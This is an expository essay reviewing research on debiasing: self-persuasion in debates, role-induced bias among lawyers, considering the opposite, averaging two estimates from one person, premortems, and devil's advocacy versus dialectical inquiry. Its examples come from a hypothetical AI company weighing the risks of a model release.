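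Knowing about the effect does not seem to prevent it. The adjudicators, who are experienced debaters, predicted a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs at the online tournaments, where the actual gap was 7.8. More experienced debaters shifted about half as far in their factual beliefs as newer ones, but just as far in their confidence. A prize of 50 euros instead of 5 for accurate answers made no clear difference. The average effect in comparable laboratory studies was nearly five times as large. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect this is because laboratories choose more divisive topics and journals prefer striking results.

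The truth favoured the proposing side about 47% of the time, so a push towards one's assigned side was about as likely to lead away from the truth as towards it. Participants stated probabilities, and their chance of winning a prize was one minus the Brier score, where a lower score is more accurate. Debaters at the online tournaments averaged 0.344 when the prize was small and 0.347 when it was large. Adjudicators, who answered the same questions but had no side to defend, averaged 0.307.

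The adjudicators' Brier scores were about 0.037 better than the debaters'. Schwardmann and colleagues attribute this difference to self-persuasion, but most of it probably has another cause. Because sides were assigned at random, a shift of size *d* toward the assigned side worsens the expected Brier score by *d*² on average. The typical shift was about 4 percentage points, half of the 7.8-point gap between the two sides, which would worsen the score by only 0.0016. A difference of 0.037 would require a shift of around 19 points. Some motions did produce shifts more than three times the average, but the adjudicators also differed from the debaters in experience and were not about to give a speech. Neither group did well, given that answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

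Self-persuasion therefore reduces accuracy only a little when it shifts beliefs slightly and in a random direction. It could reduce accuracy more in a company where everyone argues for release, because everyone's beliefs would shift the same way, with no opposing team to balance them.

### Two sides of a lawsuit

Lawyers and negotiators also argue for a side they did not choose on the merits. Spamann (2024), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned law students to represent one side in a classroom exercise and found that their predictions favoured that side within 40 minutes. The bias did not shrink when students were reminded that prediction requires a more neutral perspective than advocacy.

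The same bias can stop people from reaching agreements. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments on this bias and a study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides in such talks cite pay in comparable towns. According to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, union leaders listed towns that supported higher salaries, and board presidents listed towns that supported lower ones. Strikes were more likely where the two lists had little overlap.

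Researchers in this group have tried three remedies. The simplest was to tell people about the bias, which reduced neither the bias nor the number of failed negotiations (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff 1997, *Creating Convergence*). Disputants who had learned of the bias expected to see it in their opponent but seemed to think they were immune.

Researchers also tried role reversal, in which disputants wrote an essay on the other side's point of view. According to Scientific American, this "didn't work". The remedy that worked was having people list the weaknesses in their own case.

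Babcock and colleagues tested the effect of listing the weaknesses in one's own case with 98 business students in 49 pairs. Each pair read the same 27 pages about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. One student played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. The students predicted how much a real judge had awarded based on the same file, then had 30 minutes to settle. Each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without an agreement, and if they never agreed, the judge's award applied. Their results counted towards their grades. In about half of the pairs, the students first had to think about and list the weaknesses in their own case.

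| | No list | Listed weaknesses in own case |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that settled | 65% (17 of 26) | 96% (22 of 23) |
| Legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Plaintiff's prediction minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |

Besides asking for a list, the instructions told plaintiffs that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and defendants that judges often award more, so some students may have adjusted their predictions because of this hint. Warnings alone had failed in the researchers' earlier work, so it is more likely that the list itself helped. But the experiment had no group that received only the hint.

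Listing one's own weaknesses may work better than writing the opponent's essay because it bears directly on the prediction. A defendant can write an eloquent essay for the plaintiff and still believe it won't persuade the judge, but one who writes "I was driving too fast" has named something the judge will hold against them. Gamba and colleagues' students did shift toward the opposite side after writing for it, but they had nothing to gain afterwards by keeping their original opinion. The litigants went straight back to defending a position that affected their grades, and the company's staff would be in a similar situation after the exercise.

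The predictions also came closer together, but they did not necessarily become more accurate. Babcock and colleagues report the gaps between predictions but not how far each prediction was from the judge's award of $30,560. Paired students who made no list differed by $21,783 on average, so their predictions must have been wrong by at least about $10,900 on average. For students who listed the weaknesses in their own case, that minimum fell to about $2,300, but their actual errors could have been much larger, since both students in a pair could have predicted far too high a sum. Pairs in the listing group still often disagreed widely, but the defendant was now as likely as the plaintiff to expect the larger sum.

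In an earlier experiment by the same group, disputants who learned which side they were on only after reading the file showed no self-serving bias and settled more often than those who knew from the start. People apparently read the evidence differently once they have a side, as Greenwald's students did. A 2019 replication found an effect about half as large but still sizeable. For the March release, the company could therefore have some reviewers read the test reports and write down a probability before they learn which side they will argue.

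### Arguing both sides

If arguing for a side pulls people towards it, each person could argue for both sides. The educational psychologists David and Roger Johnson built this into a classroom method called constructive controversy. A group of four splits into two pairs. Each pair prepares one side of a question, presents it, and defends it in open discussion. The pairs then swap and present each other's position as fully and sincerely as they can. Finally, all four drop their roles and write a joint conclusion.

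In reviews of their own and others' experiments, the Johnsons report that students learn more and reason better through constructive controversy than in ordinary debates or in groups that avoid disagreement. Most of the evidence concerns mastery of school material. The reversal is also only one step in the procedure, so comparing the whole procedure with a debate cannot show how much the reversal adds. Having to reach a joint conclusion could matter more, because students who know they will have to agree have less reason to defend a weak point.

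In a 1999 article, the psychologists Thomas Budesheim and Arlene Lundquist described classroom debates in which some students defended a view they already held and others defended a view they rejected. Those who defended their own view almost always kept it, while those who defended the opposite view were more likely to change their minds. A debate in which everyone picks their own side may therefore do little except give people practice at defending what they already believe.

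One person can also play both parts on paper. In a 2017 study by the psychologists Julia Zavala and Deanna Kuhn, university students read about a troubled city and two candidates for mayor. Some wrote a persuasive essay, and others wrote a dialogue between two television commentators who disagreed about the candidates. The dialogues covered the candidates' plans more fully and tied them more closely to the city's problems. The dialogue writers also did better on a later task about how to understand disagreement between experts. Neither task had a correct answer, so the results don't show whose judgment was better. The exercise is still attractive for the company's staff because it takes an hour and needs no opponent, but they could write the regulator's part only from what they already know about the regulator.

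Arguing both sides has a clear advantage over arguing one when a person starts out undecided. If a new member of the regulator's staff has no opinion about the March release and has to argue for delay, she will probably end up leaning towards delay for no good reason. If she also argues for release, the two effects may roughly cancel, and she keeps the arguments she found for each side. But someone who has argued for release all year has already practised that side many times, and an hour spent arguing for delay does little to offset that.

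When people argue both sides, the pulls toward each side may not cancel exactly. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* examined whether one person can play roles that call for competing perspectives, as auditors do when they work for the companies they check. People who had sided with one party remained biased toward it in their private judgments, even though they had good reason to be objective. If an early role biases later judgments in this way, the order of the two sides matters, and an organiser would want half of the participants to start with each side.

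Swapping roles also cannot supply evidence that neither side has. Suppose that arguing for delay raises the company's estimate of the risk from 2% to 6%, and arguing for release lowers the regulator's from 20% to 16%. The two estimates are now closer, but their average is still 11%. An official who already relied on that average would gain nothing from the new numbers and would have to look to the teams' written reasons.

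## Does looking for reasons to be wrong reduce overconfidence?

The business students who listed the weaknesses in their own case made predictions closer to their opponents', but Babcock and colleagues did not report whether those predictions were also closer to the judge's award. Accuracy is easier to check with quiz questions because the researcher knows the answers. She can compare how sure people are with how often they are right, and see which of the two changes when people look for reasons they might be wrong.

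### Writing down reasons against an answer

*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) cites studies in which people who said they were 90% sure of an answer were right only about 75% of the time. It suggests that people settle on an answer and then think mainly of evidence for it.

In the first experiment, 73 volunteers answered general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave a probability from 50% to 100% that each answer was correct. They then answered ten more questions of similar difficulty, but before choosing they listed reasons for and against each option in a table and rated the strength of each reason. This took about three minutes per question. The results cover the 68 people who used the probability scale properly.

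| | Ordinary instructions | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average stated probability | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence (the gap between them) | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Overconfidence fell by more than two thirds. Only about a third of that fall came from lower confidence. The rest came from more correct answers, although the increase in correct answers could be due to chance. Answering 50% every time gives a Brier score of 0.25, and the score improved from barely better than that to clearly better. A little under half of the improvement came from calibration.

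Everyone had answered the ordinary questions first, so practice could explain some of the gain. In a second experiment, with 200 volunteers, Koriat and colleagues found no improvement from one set of questions to the next when the instructions stayed the same. They also simplified the task, so that people chose an answer, wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each, and then gave a probability. A reason in favour made almost no difference to overconfidence (9.8 points before, 9.4 after), presumably because people think of such reasons unprompted. A reason against reduced it from 7.4 points to 5.2, and one of each from 6.7 to 5.7.

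Koriat and colleagues concluded that only the contrary reason improved calibration, but the evidence for "only" is thin. Their calibration index improved by 0.006 both in the group that wrote only a contrary reason and in the group that wrote both reasons. The change was unlikely to be due to chance in the first group, but could easily have been in the second. They then asked 44 more people to write one reason for each option before choosing, and found no improvement. One written reason therefore does little, and the large effect came from the long version with the table. People also found the contrary reason hard to write. Of the 66 asked for one, 11 wrote mostly reasons on their own side, and the researchers dropped them from the main analysis.

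In the first experiment, people were more confident when they listed strong reasons for their chosen answer, but the strength of the reasons they listed against it made no difference. Koriat and colleagues suggest that writing contrary reasons makes people a little less sure of everything, and that they still rank their answers by the evidence in favour. A general drop in confidence would not show the company's staff which of their conclusions about the model is weak.

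Looking for reasons to be wrong can also raise or lower an estimate, depending on where it starts. The company's staff put the chance of a cyberattack at 2%, so they would list reasons why an attack might happen, which should push their estimate up. The regulator's staff start at 20% and would list reasons why an attack is less likely than that, which should push theirs down. Both groups would say that they had become less confident, and their estimates would move towards each other.

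### Being fair and considering the opposite

An alternative is to ask people to be fair. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested both approaches by repeating an earlier experiment. In that experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read evidence on whether it deters murder, and both sides became more convinced of what they already believed. In the repeat, one group was told to be as objective and unbiased as a judge or juror. The other was told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have rated a study as highly if the same study had come out the other way (instructions described in Mind Hacks, *How to overcome bias*, 2017).

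People instructed to be fair stayed biased, while those who considered the opposite rated studies on both sides about equally and did not become more extreme. A second experiment looked at impressions of personality, where people testing a hunch about someone tend to choose questions that would confirm it. Considering the opposite again corrected the bias more than an instruction to be fair did.

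People who think they are already being fair see nothing to change when told to be fair. Asking how they would have judged the opposite result gives them something to do. The company's staff could apply this to their own test reports by asking whether they would have accepted the test or faulted its method if the model had failed.

Other researchers have found similar effects on other biases. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) studied anchoring, in which a number someone has just heard pulls their own estimate toward it. The number influenced experts less when they listed arguments against it. In their research review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) concluded that people who consider other explanations for an event are less prone to think they knew the outcome all along.

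Most of these experiments measured bias, and a less biased person can still be wrong. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, compared predictions with outcomes. They asked 481 American lawyers with a case heading for trial to name the least they hoped to achieve and how likely they were to achieve it. The lawyers were overconfident, and those who had written down reasons why they might fall short were no better calibrated than the rest.

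The lawyers had worked on their cases for months and wanted to win them, whereas Koriat's volunteers had no stake in the questions they answered. Greenwald suspected that people who have already rehearsed their answers to an objection repeat them, and trial lawyers rehearse more than most people. A safety team that has spent a year on its argument for release looks more like the lawyers than the volunteers.

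### Which alternatives, and how many

Explaining why something might happen can make it seem more likely, and considering the opposite may work by undoing this effect. In a 1977 experiment, people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why the patient might later either commit suicide or contribute to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was made up, but it still seemed more likely to them after they had explained it.

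Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, tested whether people have to consider the opposite outcome to reduce bias. In three studies, some people explained one hypothetical outcome and others explained two. Explaining two removed the bias that came from explaining only one, even when the second outcome was not the opposite of the first, as long as it was plausible.

Hirt and Markman tested three accounts of why explaining a second outcome helps. People might split the difference between the two outcomes they explained, get confused and choose the middle of the scale, or realise that the outcome is hard to predict and consider other possibilities. To tell these accounts apart, Hirt and Markman used events with more than two possible outcomes. For example, a pupil who moves from special education to an ordinary class may do better, worse or about the same. If people split the difference,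 those who explain "better" and "the same" should end up more optimistic than those who explain "worse" and "the same". The results best fit the third account, as people also considered alternatives that nobody had asked them to explain.

So the company's staff could consider outcomes other than a quiet year or a catastrophe. They could explain how a criminal gang might use the model only to write better phishing emails, or how an attack might happen with a rival's model and get blamed on theirs. Either explanation could remind them how many ways the year could go.

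Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that considering more alternatives can be worse than considering fewer. Students read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some were then told who had won, half that it was the British and half that it was the Gurkhas, and listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won. Finally, they estimated how likely the outcome had been. In the first experiment they rated the other side's chances instead, and the table shows those ratings converted to the likelihood of the outcome they were told.

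| Probability given to the side named as the winner | 56 students | 79 other students |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know who had won | 45% | 48% |
| Knew, and made no list | – | 58% |
| Knew, and had to list two ways the other side could have won | 55% | 54% |
| Knew, and had to list ten ways | 76% | 68% |

The students who had to list ten ways managed about seven in the first experiment and nine in the second, and found the task much harder than did those who had to list two. They seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that the other side had little chance. The short list did no harm, but its benefit, a drop from 58% to 54%, was small and could be due to chance.

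In a follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, Sanna and Schwarz asked people for either four or twelve ways in which a college football game or the 2000 American presidential election could have gone differently. Asking for twelve backfired again, unless people blamed their difficulty in thinking of that many on their own lack of knowledge.

Koriat's volunteers avoided this trap because they stopped when they ran out of reasons. They listed about three per question, and none put more than four in any box of the table. If the company's managers ask for ten ways the release could lead to an attack, staff who get stuck at seven may become more confident in March than they were before, although they have learned only that ten are hard to think of. Asking for two or three would be safer. An expert who searches hard and finds nothing has learned something, but it is easy to confuse that with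 running out of ideas.

### Averaging two estimates from one person

Contrary reasons can also yield a second estimate, which a person can average with the first. This can help because of an identity that holds for any two estimates *a* and *b* of a true value *T*:

((*a* + *b*)/2 − *T*)² = ½[(*a* − *T*)² + (*b* − *T*)²] − ¼(*a* − *b*)²

The squared error of the average of two estimates equals the average of their squared errors minus a quarter of the squared difference between them. For example, if the true value is 100 and a person first says 140 and later 80, the squared errors are 1,600 and 400, which average 1,000. The estimates differ by 60, and a quarter of 60 squared is 900. Subtracting 900 from 1,000 leaves a squared error of 100, so the average estimate, 110, misses by 10, while the original estimates miss by 40 and 20.

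Since the subtracted term is never negative, averaging does at least as well, in expected squared error, as picking one of the two at random. But it can do worse than the better estimate. If the second guess is 120 instead of 80, the average is 130, which misses by 30, while 120 misses by 20. Averaging never beats the better estimate when both lie on the same side of the truth. It also loses when they lie on opposite sides and one is more than three times as far away as the other. For example, guesses of 140 and 90 average 115, which misses by 15, while 90 misses by 10. Someone who knows which guess is better should use it, but people seldom know which one that is.

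For someone who would otherwise keep their first guess, averaging in a second guess helps only if the average is closer to the truth than the first guess was. If the true value is 100 and the first guess is 140, any second guess between −20 and 140 helps. If the first guess is 110, the second has to fall between 70 and 110. The closer the first guess is to the truth, the narrower the range of second guesses for which averaging helps.

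Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students in Basel to guess the dates of 40 historical events. Half of them then had to assume that each guess was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and guess again. The rest just guessed again. Averaging the two guesses reduced the error by 4.1% for students who had looked for reasons and by 0.3% for the others. Averaging a student's first guess with a random other student's reduced it more, by 7.1%.

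The gap between 4.1% and 0.3% depends on how one measures improvement. Herzog and Hertwig took each student's median improvement over the 40 questions. Students who simply guessed again repeated their first answer on 20% of the questions, and 29 of the 51 students in that group had a median of exactly zero. White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the data by comparing each student's typical error before and after averaging, and found that both groups improved by 5.1 years. In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013), Herzog and Hertwig defended their measure, arguing that reluctance to change an answer is a real feature of how people think, but agreed that the advantage of looking for reasons depends on the measure.

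A larger test had a similar result. Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, gave the same instruction to some of their 285 online participants, who estimated quantities such as the lifespan of a red fox. Across all participants, the instruction reduced error no more than guessing again did. It did better only when the researchers excluded the people in each group who improved the most and the least.

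The same experiment tested overconfidence. For each question, participants gave a range that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true answer, but the ranges contained it only about a third of the time. The ranges they gave after looking for reasons to be wrong did slightly worse than their first ones. Participants had accepted that their estimates might be off but still had little idea by how much.

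### Guessing as someone who disagrees

People can also use role reversal to produce the second estimate. Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2022), in *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates*, asked people to answer again as someone they often disagree with. In five experiments with 6,425 adults, averages that included this guess were more accurate than averages of two ordinary guesses. Answering as a friend who usually agrees with them gave no such benefit.

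Fiechter (2024), in *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models*, challenged the result. Each experiment had used 6 to 12 questions, and the analysis had not accounted for the exercise helping on some questions and hurting on others. A few questions that happened to favor the exercise could therefore produce a benefit that would not recur with new ones. When Fiechter's reanalysis accounted for this variation, the benefit disappeared.

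Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2025), in *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions*, then ran three new experiments with 2,884 people, two of them with 120 questions. All the answers were percentages, such as China's share of the world's tea production. Taking the imagined friend's view produced more varied guesses. In the first experiment, the two guesses fell on opposite sides of the truth 36% of the time, compared with 21% for people who just guessed again. But taking the friend's view had a clear overall benefit in only one of the three experiments.

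The overall figure combines opposite effects on hard and easy questions. In the last experiment, the researchers had classified 15 questions as hard and 15 as easy in advance, based on earlier participants' errors. Averages using the disagreeing friend's guess were better than those using an ordinary second guess on 13 of the hard questions but only 5 of the easy ones. The algebra predicts this pattern, because a second guess far from the first improves the average when the first guess is bad and worsens it when the first guess is good.

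Van de Calseyde and Efendić found the same pattern when they counted a question as hard if people's guesses varied widely. By that measure, the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack looks like a hard question, because estimates of AI risk vary enormously. If the company's staff start at 2%, imagine that the regulator would say 20%, and average the two, they get 11%. Averaging reduces their error from 6 points to 3 if the true rate is 8%, but increases it from 1 point to 8 if the true rate is 3%. Wide disagreement between experts shows that at least one of them is far from the truth, but it does not show that the company is.

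Experts also gain less from asking themselves twice. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021), people estimated how many asterisks they had just seen on a screen. After twelve practice rounds with feedback, they became much more accurate, but averaging their own estimates no longer helped because they gave nearly the same answer each time. Averaging their estimates with other people's still helped. Calling the regulator is therefore likely to help the safety team more than spending another hour alone with the question.

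### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, people look for reasons a plan might fail, rather than reasons a quiz answer might be wrong. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the method, has the leader announce that the project has failed badly. Each team member works alone to write down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading them out. The leader uses the list to strengthen the plan.

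In a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article, Klein credited Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) with showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Their paper, *Back to the Future*, varied whether people explained an event as past or future, and as certain or merely possible. People gave more reasons, and more specific ones, when they took the outcome as certain, but setting the event in the past made little difference by itself. The experiment counted and classified reasons, so it could not show that they were correct.

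Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, tested the premortem on 178 people who assessed a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. It lowered their confidence in the plan more than a general critique, a list of pros and cons, or a list of cons alone did.

Nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment cannot show whether the lower confidence was more accurate. Hirt and Markman's work gives a reason to doubt that it was, because people who explain an event come to think it more likely. In a premortem, people explain a failure, so the exercise might lower confidence in a good plan as much as in a bad one. A better test would give premortems to teams with good plans and teams with bad ones, and check whether confidence fell further among the teams with bad plans.

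Still, the list of reasons can be useful even if the confidence rating is not. Suppose one of the company's engineers writes that a gang used the model against hospital networks, a use nobody had tested. The team can run that test before March. The premortem would then have improved the release plan, even if nobody knows whether 2% was the right estimate.

### Training on forecasts that get scored

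The best evidence that people can learn to judge uncertain events more accurately comes from forecasting tournaments. Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence research agency paid teams of academics to predict political and economic events around the world, such as elections and border clashes. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, randomly assigned volunteer forecasters to no training or to a training module that took less than an hour. The trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better in each of the four years.

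For someone who would have scored 0.25, that means a score between about 0.22 and 0.235. The gain is modest, but it is in accuracy on real events, and it lasted over months of forecasting. In an earlier paper on the tournament, Mellers and colleagues (2014) reported that training improved both calibration and resolution, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that do happen. Lower confidence alone would not improve resolution.

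The training module taught forecasters to consider other points of view, but also to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, revise as news came in and study their misses. The tournament tested the module as a whole, so we can't tell from it how much looking for contrary reasons contributed. Most of the module was about using outside evidence, so asking the company's staff how often comparable releases have led to attacks may help more than asking them to doubt themselves.

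Training can also carry over to a decision that does not look like a test. Sellier and colleagues (2019) gave 290 graduate students a training session designed to reduce confirmation bias, the habit of looking mainly for evidence that supports what one already thinks. The students also worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Because of the course schedule, some did the case before the training and others after it, and they did not know the two were connected. Those who did the case after the training were 29% less likely to choose the solution that confirmation bias favours, and their written answers suggest they searched less one-sidedly.

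The session was a computer game that gave players feedback on their mistakes as well as warnings about bias. Koriat's volunteers improved without any feedback, but only on the quiz questions they were answering at the time. Goodman-Delahunty's lawyers wrote down their reasons without any coaching and did not improve. The company's staff cannot get feedback on a catastrophe, but they can get it on smaller questions. If they forecast in January how the model will do on each of the February tests, they can score those forecasts before they have to decide about March.

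## Does an assigned devil's advocate help a group decide better?

A person looking for reasons they might be wrong can list only the ones they think of. A group can draw on more, because its members know different things, but groups often agree early and then discuss mainly what everyone already knew. Some organisations try to prevent this by assigning one member to argue against the favoured option as devil's advocate. The Catholic Church created the original post of devil's advocate in 1587. According to psychologist Charlan Nemeth's article *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), the holder argued against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that the miracles were fraudulent. The Church dropped the post in 1983.

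### Facts that only one member knows

Suppose three people at the AI company are deciding whether to release the model in March or wait until June. Five equally important facts bear on the choice.

| Fact | Favours | Head of testing | Head of security | Head of operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model passed its standard tests | March | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| A rival will release a similar model in February | March | Knows | Knows | Knows |
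| The testers had two days instead of the planned ten | June | Knows | – | – |
| One safeguard fails when users write in Welsh | June | – | Knows | – |
| The team that will watch for misuse starts in May | June | – | – | Knows |

Each person knows two reasons for March and one for June, so each prefers March. Together they know two reasons for March and three for June. If they open the meeting by stating their preferences, all three say March, and they may never mention the facts that would have changed their minds. Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile, because the best answer becomes clear only if members share the facts that each holds alone.

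The facts that favour June are less likely to come up because only one person knows each of them. *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups* (Klocke, 2007) describes a model in which each member is equally likely to mention any fact they know. If that chance is one half, a fact known to all three members comes up with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, while a fact known to one person comes up half the time. All three reasons for June come up in only one meeting in eight. Members also tend to trust a fact more when someone else can confirm it, so the Welsh problem may have little influence even if the head of security raises it.

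Garold Stasser and William Titus ran the first such experiment in 1985. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports that 83% of their groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did when each member had just some of them. Other researchers have replicated the result several times.

More talk is not enough to solve the problem. *How to improve group decision making* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a meta-analysis of 72 studies in which groups that talked more tended to share less of the information that only some members had. A later meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, cited in *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021), found that groups decided better the more of their members' unique facts they brought up (a correlation of 0.56). But the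 same paper cites an estimate that almost half of all groups would still choose wrongly after sharing everything, because members interpret new facts in light of the preference they arrived with.

### Groupthink

In 1971 the psychologist Irving Janis argued that a close-knit group under stress can want agreement so much that its members stop criticising the plan. They keep doubts to themselves, take silence for consent and pressure anyone who objects. Janis called this groupthink, and based the theory on American policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the neglect of Pearl Harbor's defences. One of Janis's remedies was to assign a member to play devil's advocate at each meeting.

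Groupthink theory has done badly in tests. In *Groupthink* (2022), Aldag, a critic of the theory, cites an experiment by Won-Woo Park that tested 23 of its predictions. Two held up, and seven results were clearly the opposite of what the theory predicted. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a review friendlier to the theory, describes a re-examination of ten historical cases. It found that faults in a group's structure and procedures were associated with the symptoms Janis described, but that close ties between members, which Janis thought essential, hardly mattered.

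Esser also reports that Clark McCauley re-examined Janis's cases and concluded that in two of them, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam, some advisers agreed in public while doubting in private. In four others, the advisers had come to believe in the plan. Assigning a devil's advocate can help a private doubter speak up, but if everyone sincerely favours the plan, the advocate has to invent objections.

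### Two ways to organise the objections

In offices, a devil's advocate is often one person who speaks up in a meeting, but management researchers have mostly tested a more formal version, in which half of the group criticises the other half's plan. They have compared it with dialectical inquiry, in which the critics must also propose their own plan. Richard Mason published the first study of dialectical inquiry in 1969.

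| Step | Devil's advocacy | Dialectical inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half of the group writes down a plan and its assumptions | Half of the group writes down a plan and its assumptions |
| 2 | The other half writes a critique of both | The other half writes down opposite assumptions and builds a counterplan on them |
| 3 | The first half revises the plan, and the critics respond, until both halves accept it | The two halves debate until they agree which assumptions to keep |
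| 4 | The group records the plan that survived | The group writes a new plan from the agreed assumptions |

The company's plan might assume that its testers were as skilled as the criminals who would misuse the model. A devil's advocate would ask how anyone knows this. Critics in a dialectical inquiry would assume that the criminals are more skilled, and might propose a counterplan, such as giving the model only to vetted customers in March and to everyone else in June. Cosier (1981), in *Dialectical Inquiry in Strategic Planning*, suggested that the counterplan might be unnecessary, because the benefit could come from questioning the assumptions.

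### Better plans that members like less

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with a consensus approach, in which members discuss the problem freely until they agree. Groups worked on a business case, and judges rated their recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Groups using either devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry got higher ratings than the consensus groups for both recommendations and assumptions. Dialectical inquiry did better than devil's advocacy only on assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together.

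A second experiment used middle managers who were rising fast in their companies and took part in strategic planning. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, again found that both procedures led to better decisions than consensus but lower acceptance of those decisions. Managers who used the procedures said they had reconsidered their own assumptions more. This time the two procedures did equally well. With practice, groups using any of the three approaches decided better and faster, and their members reacted more favourably, so some of the discomfort may come from unfamiliarity with the exercise.

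Lower acceptance may be reasonable, because members who have just heard good objections to a plan ought to be less sure of it. A manager who reports full confidence after a critique may not have listened. But lower acceptance may also be a problem, because the people who decide often have to carry the decision out. If the head of operations leaves the meeting unconvinced that June is right, the extra three months may pass without much testing.

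In Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, groups that used either of the two procedures produced better recommendations and assumptions than their members did on average when working alone. Beating the average does not mean a group beat its best member, and a company with one outstanding analyst would want to know whether it did.

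Later experiments produced conflicting results about which procedure is better. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more options and chose a better one than groups using dialectical inquiry. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers ran a simulated company instead of discussing a written case. Those who used dialectical inquiry left their companies best placed for the long term and were the most satisfied. The task and the way researchers set up the procedures seem to matter more than which procedure a group uses.

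### Pooling the studies

Charles Schwenk tried to settle the dispute by combining the experiments statistically. His first meta-analysis, *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (Schwenk, 1989), reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise his second, published in 1990, as showing that individuals who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who did not.

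That result is about individuals. Many of the early experiments had no groups. Each participant received an expert's advice by itself, with a critique, or with a counterplan, and then made a prediction. The usual baseline was the expert's advice by itself, which is a weak comparison because almost any second opinion adds something to a single report.

The predictions also came from an unusual task. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy*, noted that much of this research had people learn to predict a number from several clues only loosely related to it. Researchers could score the predictions, an advantage over judges' ratings of a business plan. But Schweiger and Finger found signs that the order in which people saw the material affected the results, and they doubted that earlier experiments had tested the two procedures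 properly.

The evidence therefore has a gap where the company needs it, because studies with a correct answer mostly tested people working alone, while studies of groups mostly used ratings to measure quality. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues add that the benefit in groups may come from having any procedure. A devil's advocate session makes a group write down its assumptions and go through the plan twice, and a consensus group that did the same without a critic might also improve.

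The most recent synthesis, Fjermestad's *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (2019), counts 52 studies in the fifty years after Mason's. Experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies in organisations suggest that dialectical inquiry works. The results also depend on whether participants make the arguments themselves or only receive them. Fjermestad observes that managers lead the process in the field studies but not in the experiments. The difference may also arise partly because a firm that has just spent weeks on an exercise is unlikely to call it useless, and a case study has no second firm for comparison.

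### An objector who means it

Nemeth suspected that people would treat an assigned critic differently from someone who sincerely disagreed, and began to test this in 1998. Participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and sent messages by computer. The researchers had written in advance the messages each participant saw from the others. The groups discussed how much money an injured person should get for pain and suffering, and chose one of eight bands, the lowest being $1 to $75,000 and the highest more than $525,000. Every participant preferred less than $150,000.

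In some groups everyone else appeared to agree. In others, one member argued for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate, using the same words in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own, and these covered both sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting the position they already held, according to Spirituality & Health. The advocate seems to have given them practice at answering objections.

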